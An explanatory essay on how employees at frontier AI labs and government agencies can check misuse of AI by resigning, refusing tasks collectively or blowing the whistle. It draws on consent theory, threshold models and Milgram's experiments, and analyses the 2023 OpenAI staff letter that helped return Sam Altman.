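# Employee exit and collective refusal as checks on AI developers and government agencies

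## How can employees restrain the institution they work for?

People who work for a company or a government agency can limit what its leaders do with it by resigning, declining a task, protesting together, or telling outsiders what they know. Soldiers, clerks and factory workers have done so, and the same acts now matter in artificial intelligence because a handful of companies build the most capable models. These companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Several of these labs aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people.

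Whoever controls an AI system could use it to break the law, escape accountability, or take power illegitimately. Courts, legislatures and company boards exist to prevent that, but they often learn of a decision only after employees have carried it out. Whether employees can do anything useful with their earlier knowledge depends on how much their leaders need them, and on what the law and their employer can do to them if they refuse. This differs a good deal between private labs and government agencies. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, with some from Britain, where Google DeepMind has staff in London.

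### The consent theory of power

Around 1552, Étienne de la Boétie wrote *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* to ask why millions of people obey one man. He pointed out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he relies on some of his subjects to spy on and beat the others. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he wrote, in the English translation titled *Anti-Dictator*. He argued that subjects don't need to attack a tyrant because it is enough to stop supporting him.

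Four centuries later the American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this thought into a theory of how nonviolent resistance works. His *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) traced a ruler's power to six sources: authority (people's belief that the ruler has a right to command), the number of people who help, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation, even punishment, because somebody has to make the arrests. The social scientist Brian Martin, in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), called this the consent theory of power. The theory covers employees as well as citizens, since Sharp's *Social Power and Political Freedom* counted a ruler's paid "helpers" and agents among the people who weaken him by withdrawing their cooperation.

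AI engineers mostly contribute skills and knowledge. A chief executive usually cannot retrain a model alone to change its behavior, and a general who wants to use it needs people to install and run it. Sharp observed that rulers need more help when their control is more detailed. Staff should therefore have more leverage over an ambitious misuse than over a small one.

La Boétie was the first to notice that the theory has a problem, because the people whose refusal would hurt a ruler most are the ones he pays best. La Boétie wrote that five or six favourites keep the tyrant in place, six hundred people profit under them, six thousand hold posts under the six hundred, and millions are tied to the tyrant through this chain. The people he pays best do not even wait for orders, because their position depends on guessing what he wants. The comparison with frontier labs is limited, since they are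 lawful businesses and most of what they ask of staff is unobjectionable. But labs pay partly in shares that employees own only after a period of service, so an engineer who is months away from owning them has a reason to stay quiet.

Sharp's account also allows for failure. He held that disobedience thwarts rulers in proportion to the number who disobey, the number of institutions that join in, and how far the rulers depend on both. Dependence matters a lot here, because if a project can go ahead with fifty people, a thousand refusals elsewhere in the company may change nothing. A project's minimum workforce is the smallest share of staff with which it can still proceed, and AI that does the staff's work would shrink that share. An employer can also hire replacements, which the ruler of a country cannot easily do.

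### Exit, voice and loyalty

Consent theory is about withdrawing help, and deals less with whether a dissatisfied person should leave or stay and argue. The standard account of that choice is *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) by the economist Albert Hirschman. Exit means leaving an organisation, or credibly threatening to leave. Voice means trying to change it from within by objecting, petitioning or organising. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps a member from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work.

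Hirschman began by asking why nobody clamoured for reform of Nigeria's railways, which performed badly. His explanation, as Roger Lowenstein (2025) retold it in the Wall Street Journal, was that easy exit had weakened voice, because the angriest freight customers had switched to private truckers and stopped complaining to the railways. In Lowenstein's political example, Cuba's government tolerated some emigration because people who had left could not cause unrest at home.

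Exit and voice can also support each other. Managers pay more attention to an objector who might leave, so voice is often weak when exit is impossible. But Hirschman worried that when exit is too easy, the people who care most leave first. In a lab, each controversial decision would then drive out a few of the staff most likely to resist the next one, and their replacements would have known about the decision when they applied.

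Employees who stay do not always have an effective voice either. Hirschman noticed that officials in the Johnson administration who doubted the Vietnam War seldom resigned in public. Their colleagues treated them as resident dissenters, listened to them, and discounted their objections as predictable. Some who stay do not object at all. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026, described an atmosphere close to resignation among former colleagues, who accepted that the race to build ever stronger AI was happening and tried to do their own part of it as safely as they could.

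Coxon's departure is a good test of the railway argument, because he became much louder after he left. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. *Good people refuse to do bad things*, an engineer's blog post (Antonin, 2026), put the number of views at more than 115 million. Researchers had quit AI labs with similar warnings before, but this time the exit prompted others to speak up. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there (work on making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

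Hirschman recognised that nobody can completely leave an institution whose harms reach everyone. An official who resigns from a ministry still lives under its policies, and may resign in order to fight them from outside. Joe Benton (2026) explained a similar move in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. He went to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are.

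The effect of such exits is harder to establish. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, described a surge of public attention after Coxon's post, but noted that the labs' chief executives added to it by calling for a slowdown in the same days. Public attention also does not necessarily change an institution's decisions.

A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, urged lab employees who prioritize safety to leave. He granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought this did not justify staying, because safety work inside the labs was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He may well be right about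 the pace of development, but his argument applies poorly to misuse. If the staff with the strongest scruples all leave, a chief executive who asks for something illegal will be asking people who are less likely to refuse.

### One engineer, several choices

Exit and voice leave out two acts that matter in a workplace: refusing a particular task while keeping the job, and telling someone else what is going on (disclosure).

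Suppose a manager at a frontier lab asks an engineer to remove a safeguard that stops a model from helping to identify journalists' sources. Only the chief executive's office will receive the altered version.

An employee asked to remove a safeguard at an AI lab can object to her manager, write to the board, or circulate a petition. These are all forms of voice, and the lab keeps her labor while she uses them. She may lose the argument and then remove the safeguard herself.

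An employee at an AI lab can refuse a task. The lab loses her labour on that job, but her manager can ask someone else to do it. If everyone who knows that part of the system also declines, the manager will struggle to find someone else. This is collective refusal, in which several employees turn down the same work together. She could also refuse covertly, by working slowly or badly. That is safer for her, but her colleagues won't know she is refusing and so have no reason to join in.

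If an employee resigns, the lab loses all her work, including the parts she never objected to. She loses her salary, possibly her shares, and her ability to see what the lab does next. Unless she explains herself, the remaining staff may never learn why she left. A credible threat to resign can have some of the same effect while she gives up less, provided that losing her would hurt the lab.

Disclosure, by contrast, leaves the lab just as able to do the job but deprives the chief executive of secrecy. The engineer is whistleblowing when she reports wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, such as a director, a regulator, a member of Congress or a journalist. Antonin compares Coxon with a well-known whistleblower, the Facebook employee (Frances Haugen) whose company's internal research on teenagers' body image reached the public in 2021. Coxon gave his own judgement of his employers, while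 Haugen brought documents that outsiders could check without trusting her.

People often combine these acts. The engineer might object, then refuse, then resign and talk to a reporter. The distinctions still matter because employers can respond to each act differently, and the law treats each differently.

### Whose misuse?

In the engineer's case, her own leaders initiate the misuse, and she finds out because they need her to do something odd. This is common when leaders misuse a system their staff built, because somebody has to change the model, grant unusual access or switch off the logs that record what users ask.

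A customer can misuse a model without leaving any such trace at the lab. Suppose a government agency buys the ordinary model and uses it to compile lists of the president's critics. No one at the lab has done anything unusual, and if the agency runs the model on its own secure network, the lab's staff may have no way to see what the agency asks it to do. If the agency first asked for a version without the safeguard, staff would know about the request but would still have to guess its purpose.

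The agency's own staff, such as the analyst who types the query or the officer who receives the list, are the people in a position to notice misuse. Lab employees can refuse to supply a customer they distrust, but that decision covers a whole contract, and they must usually make it in advance and on little evidence. Agency staff can refuse a particular act, so much depends on what government workers are free to do, and they face stricter rules than lab employees.

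### Four kinds of worker

Four kinds of people could be in the engineer's position. A lab employee works for a private company on unclassified projects. A cleared contractor also works for a private company, but on secret government projects that require a security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information. A civil servant works directly for a government agency, and a soldier serves under military discipline. The table outlines their situation in the United States.

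| | Leaving | Declining a task |
|---|---|---|
| Lab employee | Can resign at any time, often at the price of shares not yet earned | The company can usually dismiss an employee who refuses alone; the law protects some joint action over working conditions |
| Cleared contractor | Can resign, but the duty of secrecy continues | The company can dismiss, and the government can withdraw the clearance that similar jobs require |
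| Civil servant | Can resign | The agency can discipline, usually through set procedures; federal law makes striking a crime |
| Soldier | Must normally serve out the agreed term | A court martial can punish disobedience of a lawful order, but a soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful one, whose illegality would be plain to a person of ordinary understanding |

Leaving gets harder from the top of the table to the bottom. People lower in the table probably also know more about government misuse, since civil servants and soldiers are closer to it than anyone at a lab. A person can move to a different row without changing jobs. If the government classified a lab's research, for example, the lab's engineers would need clearances to continue their current work.

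### What refusal needs in order to work

Sharp thought noncooperation succeeds when it is widespread, when people keep it up despite punishment, and when rulers depend on what is being withheld. This suggests three conditions for employees: the leaders must need them for the misuse, and the employees must be able to coordinate and to bear the consequences. Employees must also know about the misuse. Sharp had less reason to dwell on this condition because people generally know when they live under a dictatorship, whereas an engineer who adjusts one component may not know what the whole system is for.

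Employers can influence each of these factors. They can keep staff ignorant by compartmentalising secret work, so that each person sees only the part they need. They can also train replacements or automate the work. Barring colleagues from discussing their work makes coordination harder, which matters because many people will refuse only once enough others have. Sharp warned that rulers can deal one by one with subjects who lack an organisation of their own. Employees also risk personal losses when they leave or refuse. By Antonin's account, Coxon gave up shares that he would have owned two months later. A soldier who refuses an order in the mistaken belief that it is unlawful risks prison.

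Employees' leverage depends on how much their employer would lose if they withheld their work, compared with how much they would lose themselves. A specialist whom nobody can replace may have plenty of leverage alone, while a junior engineer may have almost none until dozens of colleagues join.

Collective refusal is demanding because it needs all four conditions at once. Disclosure needs only one person who has the information and can bear the consequences of revealing it, even if the leaders could do without that person. But it then depends on a court, a legislature or the public being willing and able to act in time.

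## When does refusing or threatening to quit work?

### One employee's bargaining power

An employee who threatens to quit forces her employer to choose between giving in and losing her. Her chances of success depend on how much her absence would cost and whether her managers believe she would leave. For example, an engineer might refuse her manager's request to remove a safeguard when each week of delay would cost the lab $200,000. If a replacement needs ten weeks to learn the system, her refusal costs the lab $2 million. If a colleague can take over right away, it costs almost nothing, however talented she is.

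An employee's leverage depends on how scarce her skills are for the particular task. Even a celebrated researcher has none if any competent programmer can do the job in an afternoon, as may be true of removing a safeguard. Deadlines matter too. A ten-week delay is a serious problem for a chief executive who needs the altered model before an election next month, but only a nuisance for one who can wait.

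Whether her threat is credible also depends on how much she would lose by leaving. If she would forfeit $1.5 million in unvested shares, her manager may reasonably doubt that she will go. If a rival lab offers her a job and makes up $1.2 million of the loss, leaving costs her only $300,000 and the threat becomes believable. Scarce skills therefore strengthen her position both by making her slower to replace and by attracting outside offers. Her threat is also more credible the week after a large block of shares vests than the week before.

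Even a believable threat may fail if the misuse is worth more to her leaders than $2 million. An executive trying to stay out of prison might pay that. Sharp points out that ambitious misuse needs more helpers, which gives the helpers more leverage as a group but does little for one engineer. The lab can also give the task to someone else, so to stop the project she usually needs her colleagues to refuse too.

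### How refusal spreads

Many people will refuse only if others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled such decisions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must act before the benefits of joining them outweigh the drawbacks for her. His main example was a riot, but he also applied the model to strikes. Striking with only a few others is risky, especially for people whose jobs are insecure, so he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

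Let r be the share of staff who are refusing, and let F(r) be the share whose threshold is r or lower, meaning they are willing to refuse once a share r of staff are refusing. If r refuse today, F(r) will refuse tomorrow. The share refusing grows until r = F(r), when nobody still working has seen enough refusals to join.

Suppose ten engineers receive the same order, and each will refuse it once a certain number of the others have refused. If these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the engineer with threshold 0 refuses alone, the engineer with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all ten have refused. If the engineer with threshold 1 instead needed to see two refusals, only the engineer with threshold 0 would refuse.

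| Already refusing | Willing to refuse, first team | Willing to refuse, second team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |

The second team stops at one refusal, where r and F(r) both equal 0.1, even though the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. A director who looked at the second team would conclude that one employee was a crank and the other nine were content. Granovetter warned against this inference. Company boards could use the warning, since one more refusal may be enough to set off a collective refusal in a quiet workforce.

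People who strongly want to act may still not do so. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) imagined a group in which everyone badly wants to act but will do so only after one other person has (a threshold of 1). Nobody is willing to go first (a threshold of 0), so nobody ever acts.

The complete cascade in the first team is fragile in other ways. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 people drawn at random from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 percent was equally common. In 37 percent of these crowds nobody would start, and in another 14 percent one person would start but nobody would follow. About half the crowds would therefore do almost nothing, although they came from the same population as the rest. A manager with several teams can exploit this by taking the order to a second team when the first one refuses.

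Real people are less exact than this. They may refuse early in anger or go back to work out of fear. Macy and Evtushenko added a little of this randomness to simulated groups and found, to their surprise, that it made the outcome more predictable. In the second team, for example, if any one of the nine refuses on impulse, two people are refusing, and the other eight follow in turn. The effect was much stronger in larger groups, so a single missing link probably matters less in a company of thousands than in a team of ten. These results come from simulations, however, and Granovetter's original article did not test the model on real groups either.

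### Penalties, secrecy and hidden objections

An employer can prevent collective refusal without changing anybody's opinion. Suppose the lab announces that refusers will lose their bonuses, and each engineer in the first team now needs one more colleague to join them than before. The thresholds then run from 1 to 10, so nobody goes first, and all ten do the work while disliking it as much as ever. The lab could get nearly the same result more easily by speaking privately with the engineer whose threshold was 1, since that is enough to turn the first team into the second. Legal protection, a union or a good outside offer lowers thresholds, and helps most when it reaches the people who would move first.

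Secrecy doesn't change anyone's threshold, but it hides refusals from the people they might persuade. Suppose the lab splits the first team into two groups of five that may not talk to each other, with thresholds of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 in one group and 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 in the other. In the first group, one engineer refuses and the rest wait for a second refusal. Nobody in the other group refuses, so the lab has reduced the number of refusals from ten to one without threatening anyone.

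Granovetter took thresholds as given. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) offered an account of where they come from, as part of a theory of why revolutions surprise people. He distinguished a person's private preference, which she would reveal in a secret ballot, from the one she expresses in public. Other people reward or punish her for her public stand, and these rewards and punishments favour the opposition more as it grows. But she also suffers for betraying what she believes. She publicly supports the side that gives her the better combination of reputation and integrity. Those who most dislike the regime therefore tend to oppose it publicly first, when the opposition still looks weak, and milder critics wait until it is safer.

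Preference falsification, Kuran's term for hiding one's real views, explains how a hated government can look secure until shortly before it falls. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but the monarchy collapsed sixteen months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applied the theory to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who concealed their dislike of communist rule had misled one another and themselves about the chances of an uprising.

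Kuran assumed that one citizen's choice has a negligible effect on who governs, but one of ten engineers on a lab's project may decide whether it goes ahead. Close colleagues also often have some idea of each other's views. Still, like a secret ballot for Kuran's citizens, an anonymous poll could show staff how many others object before anyone has to object openly, though not how many are prepared to refuse. Public protest can also overstate private objection, because some people join a growing movement mainly to avoid standing out. That makes it harder to interpret the letter that most OpenAI employees signed in November 2023, apparently in a cascade.

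### How many refusals stop a project?

A cascade of refusals can be large and still fail to stop a project. Let m be the minimum share of its staff that the project needs. If a share r refuses, 1 − r remains. Refusal stops the project only if that remainder is smaller than m, so r must exceed 1 − m, which is called the blocking condition.

If the work needs at least 60 percent of the staff (m = 0.6), it stops only if more than 40 percent refuse. In a team of ten, six people can just manage after four refusals, but a fifth refusal stops the work. If the work needs only 10 percent of the staff (m = 0.1), more than 90 percent must refuse. In a team of ten, that means everyone, because one engineer is enough to continue.

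Now suppose that five of the ten engineers have thresholds from 0 to 4 and the other five would never refuse. The cascade stops at r = 0.5. This blocks the project if m is 0.6 but not if m is 0.1, even though the engineers behave the same way and take the same risks in both cases. An engineer who works out that one compliant colleague is enough to continue the project may see no point in giving up her job. This raises her threshold, unless she is refusing for the sake of her own conscience.

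Blocking a project is harder when the lab can replace people who refuse. If it can quickly bring in new people equal to a share h of the original team, r must exceed 1 − m + h. With m at 0.6 and h at 0.2, more than 60 percent of the team must refuse, instead of more than 40 percent. If h grows over time, a refusal that blocks the project at first may end up only delaying it. The delay can still be useful if a court or legislature uses the time to act.

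The formula treats staff as interchangeable, but they rarely are. If only five people in a company of a thousand can alter a safeguard, the relevant team has five members. If any one of them can do it alone, m is 0.2. The other 995 matter only if a wider strike would hurt the company's other work. Institutions sometimes choose m deliberately, for instance by deciding how many missile crews must vote for a launch.

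### What Milgram's experiments found

Thresholds are hard to measure at work because nobody can rerun a dispute with a different number of refusers, but a laboratory experiment can come closer to that. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men from around New Haven for what they took to be a study of memory at Yale. Each man, as "teacher", was told to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the level by 15 volts each time, up to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter gave up to four scripted prompts, starting with "Please continue" and ending with the claim that he had no choice. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 he fell silent.

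Of the 40 men, 26 continued to 450 volts, and none stopped before 300. Fourteen Yale psychology students who had read a description of the experiment expected, on average, that about 1 percent would reach 450 volts. The men had no financial reason to continue, since the experimenter had told them they could keep the $4.50 fee whatever happened.

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of the variants Milgram ran and found that 43.6 percent of the 740 participants went to the maximum of 450 volts. The famous figure of nearly two thirds comes from particular versions. In the baseline version, where the teacher could hear the learner cry out, 25 of 40 obeyed to the end. In another, two more teachers, both actors, refused to continue while the experimenter urged the real participant on, and only 4 of 40 went to 450 volts.

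These two results give a rough estimate of F. With no example to follow, 15 of 40 people (37.5 percent) refused at some point. After two peers had refused, 36 of 40 (90 percent) did. If the two groups of participants were otherwise alike, about half of all participants would defy the experimenter only after seeing peers do so. Pressure to obey had a much smaller effect. When the two actors pressed the participant to obey, 29 of 40 obeyed to the end, four more than in the baseline.

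In another variant, the participant only read out the questions while an actor gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end. An engineer who cleans data for a surveillance system also contributes indirectly, so their role is closer to reading the questions than to giving the shocks.

Later work has not settled how far these numbers hold. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, reported that only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed in studies that included orders to give real shocks. The effect of defiant peers is less certain. In Jerry Burger's partial replication of Milgram's procedure, published in 2009, seeing one peer refuse made little difference. Burger used one defiant peer where Milgram had used two, and he ended the sessions much earlier, so it is hard to say why the results differed.

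Critics have also questioned what Milgram measured. In *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Lönnqvist (2026) accepted that the experiments show that situations influence behavior, but argued that Milgram adjusted the procedure to produce high compliance and presented the results selectively. According to Lönnqvist, many participants doubted that the shocks were real, which would make their obedience less alarming. But such doubt fits poorly with the sweating and trembling that Milgram described, and with his participants' ratings of the last shocks as close to extremely painful.

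David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked recordings of 136 sessions of Milgram's obedience experiments against the five steps that a teacher had to complete for each shock (PsyPost, *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, 2026). People who kept giving shocks had stopped following the full procedure, for example by skipping the announcement of the voltage, according to Robbins in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*. A rival explanation to blind obedience is "engaged followership", the idea that people went on because they believed in the scientific cause. Jarrett (2017) called it the most prominent current explanation in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not*. It may fit a frontier lab better than blind obedience does, since many of the lab's staff joined because they believe in what it is trying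 to build. If so, leaders who want help with a misuse will try to present it as part of the mission.

These experiments can't be used to estimate how often engineers would refuse. Milgram's participants had an hour among strangers and nobody to consult, while an engineer may have weeks to think, talk to friends and call a lawyer, which should make refusal easier. But she can lose her income, and she is unlikely to hear the person she harms protest, as Milgram's participants did. The experiments do support the narrower idea that the same kind of person may comply alone and refuse alongside others, though Burger's result is a reason for caution. They are much weaker evidence about whether refusal works, because in Milgram's original design a participant who held out against all four prompts ended the session, and the experimenter had no one to replace him.

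## What did the 2023 OpenAI employee letter show?

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. The employees were defending their leader against the directors whose job was to restrain him. So although the case is often cited as proof of how much power AI researchers have, it is awkward evidence that they would use that power to prevent misuse.

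OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled the company that made ChatGPT. The directors' duty was to the charity's mission of making AGI benefit humanity, rather than to investors. The six directors were chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

### From Friday to Tuesday

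On Friday 17 November, the board announced that it had removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It also took Brockman off the board. He and three senior researchers resigned within hours. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

On Saturday the directors discussed bringing Altman back. That evening most employees publicly declared their support for him and Brockman. Talks at the office on Sunday failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group.

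The employees' letter began circulating on Monday 20 November. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported around 500 signatures that morning and more than 700 by the afternoon. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), which relied on people with direct knowledge. Another count was 745, and both figures are about 97 percent of the staff. The Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that it had obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

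The letter's wording was slightly softer than the headlines. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* prints the text, in which the signatories said they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, though they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their terms. They wanted every director to resign, two new independent directors to be appointed, and Altman and Brockman to return. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier, also signed.

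Late on Tuesday night, Pacific time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a new interim board of former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor, economist Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo. The staff did not get everything they wanted. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman did not regain theirs, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. In March 2024 the investigation concluded that his behavior "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

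### Why the threat was credible

If all 747 signatories had left, 23 people would have remained, or 3 percent of the staff, which was below any plausible minimum for running OpenAI. ChatGPT might have kept running for a while, but 23 people could not have repaired, secured and improved it for long. If the company needed half its staff to survive, the directors would have had to recruit more than 360 people almost at once, just after its own researchers had left.

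Employees also had job offers elsewhere. Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who left, and the head of Salesforce publicly offered to match the pay and shares of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, Fortune (2023) reported. In spring 2026, Toner testified in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. She said that in the board's view, Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back, California Insider reported.

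Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that within 24 hours the company had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ the OpenAI staff. Microsoft estimated that hiring Altman and his colleagues could cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. Courthouse News reported that Nadella was worried about a mass departure and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining a rival such as Google.

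A pending share sale also strengthened the threat. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the deal was in its final stages. The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock. If current employees had sold all of it, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each, though some sellers were outside investors and holdings were surely uneven.

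A payout that is weeks away normally keeps people in their jobs, as unvested shares do. But Fortune (2023) called the sale "as good as dead" without Altman, so an employee who stayed on under Shear would probably have lost the payout anyway. Employees therefore had less to lose by leaving, and everyone with shares had a reason to want Altman back. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale was on again once he returned. It closed by February 2024.

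Many of the signatories may not have meant their threat to quit. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, drawing on interviews by Business Insider, quoted a former employee who called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Staff had reasons to stay at OpenAI, including their shares, and they could have lost some of those under exit agreements that became public in 2024. The Irish Times reported that the directors were ready to test whether people would really quit, which suggests that they suspected a bluff.

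How much a bluff matters depends on how many employees the company needs to keep operating. If half of the signatories had stayed after all, OpenAI would have kept about 396 people, just enough if it needed half its staff. But the researchers with the best outside offers would probably have left first, and they were the hardest to replace. If the board had refused the letter's demands on the assumption that employees were bluffing, it would have risked the company on a guess about whether a few dozen people would leave.

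### Pressure to sign

The growth from 500 signatures to 747 in a day looks like one of Granovetter's cascades. Unlike in most workplace revolts, the early signatories included several executives, so a junior engineer who signed was agreeing with her managers. By Monday afternoon signing was the safer choice, because if Altman returned, anybody could compare the list with the staff directory and find the few who had not supported him.

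Some employees felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech's summary of the Business Insider interviews. Toner said in 2024 that many had feared retaliation if they did not back Altman. Neither account establishes how many people signed reluctantly. Toner was also explaining her own defeat, and the employees spoke to Business Insider anonymously. But even if a hundred people signed only out of fear, the other 647 made up 84 percent of the staff, and losing them would have been enough to cripple the company. Reluctant signatures matter more if the letter is used to measure how much employees trusted Altman.

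The two best-documented cases suggest that the letter measured this poorly. In 2023, Sutskever had written a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He confirmed this in testimony in May 2026 and said he had later signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Money may not explain his change of heart, because he said in a deposition that he was not concerned at the time about losing his shares, although his stake was worth about $7 billion by 2026 (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

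Murati publicly supported Altman that weekend. Yet Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo had come from her. In testimony played to the jury in 2026, she described Altman "creating chaos" and telling different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Neither Murati nor Sutskever necessarily lied in public about what they wanted, since a person can distrust a chief executive and still think that losing him would ruin the company.

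### Did the staff overrule the board?

The simplest interpretation is that employees overruled the board in two working days. Fortune (2023) wrote within the week that the threat of a brain drain had ended the attempt to remove Altman. Toner's testimony supports this interpretation, since she was one of the people the threat was meant to persuade.

However, the employees had powerful help. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported talk of writing the investors' holdings down to zero. According to Toner's account in Fortune (2023), a company lawyer told her that she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign at once. After Sutskever changed sides, three people faced all this pressure.

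Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some proposed directors and approved others, and GeekWire described messages in which Microsoft executives and Altman discussed candidates. The employees could make it impossible for the old board to continue, but the letter gave them no say over the new one beyond the names they had suggested. The staff, the management and the largest investor overruled the board together, and nobody knows whether the staff could have done it alone.

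### What were they defending?

A less flattering interpretation is that employees protected a popular boss and their own wealth from the only body that could hold him to account. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake. A Fortune reporter covering the share sale wrote that, as they understood it, a venture capital firm had helped draft the petition.

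Self-interest played a part, but staff also had very little information, because the board had not explained its decision even inside the company. In the letter, the employees complained that the directors lacked competence and judgement and had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever remembered Toner saying something similar when executives warned her that OpenAI would collapse. An employee who heard this, and had seen no evidence against Altman, could reasonably conclude that the board was the greater danger.

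The directors did have evidence. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, gives an example from winter 2022. Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Sutskever gave three directors a more direct warning, telling them he did not think Altman should have his finger on the button for AGI, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*.

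Toner said soon after the firing that its cause was lack of trust, not AI safety. At the trial she cited Altman's resistance to the board's oversight and doubts about his honesty. Lack of trust is also a safety problem, because a board cannot prevent misuse by a chief executive who misinforms it.

None of this settles whether the directors were right. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he had relied on second-hand information from Murati and had not checked it with the people involved. The witnesses in Musk v. Altman testified under oath, but the jury decided in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on whether Altman had misled anyone.

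The board lost the support it needed because it acted in secret. Sutskever sent his 52-page memo only to the three outside directors, in a form that would disappear, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard about them. Keeping the plan from Altman also kept the evidence from 770 people whose reaction would decide the outcome. Sutskever said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

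### Would they have stopped Altman?

Suppose that Altman, after returning to his job, had asked a team to secretly alter a model for his own political use. All four conditions for refusal would have been harder to meet. Employees knew about his dismissal in November 2023 because the board announced it, but most of the company might never hear of a secret alteration.

They would also be easier to do without. The letter worked because OpenAI could not run on 23 people, but that many may be enough to alter one model. Coordinating would be harder, since the executives who were among the first to sign in 2023 might be the ones giving the order. Employees would also have a financial reason to stay silent, because exposing a chief executive could wreck a share sale like the one they rescued in 2023 by supporting him. An investor who profits from his leadership would have little reason to offer jobs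 to the people who brought him down.

The letter does not show that the signatories would have helped Altman break the law. They had seen no proof of serious wrongdoing, and someone who signs a letter to save her company may well refuse to commit a crime for its chief executive. Sutskever and Murati show that even very senior staff will gather evidence against a leader, at least in private. The letter is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI depended on its employees in 2023, but we can infer little from it about whether they would use that dependence against a leader they liked.

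The letter is more informative about what happens when a board tries to remove such a leader. Employees who do not know the board's reasons may take his side, and they can reverse the decision before the directors have made their case. A board that dismissed a chief executive for misuse would need to show its staff convincing evidence almost immediately, ideally before anyone else offered them jobs.

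## When have staff protests changed military AI work at technology companies?

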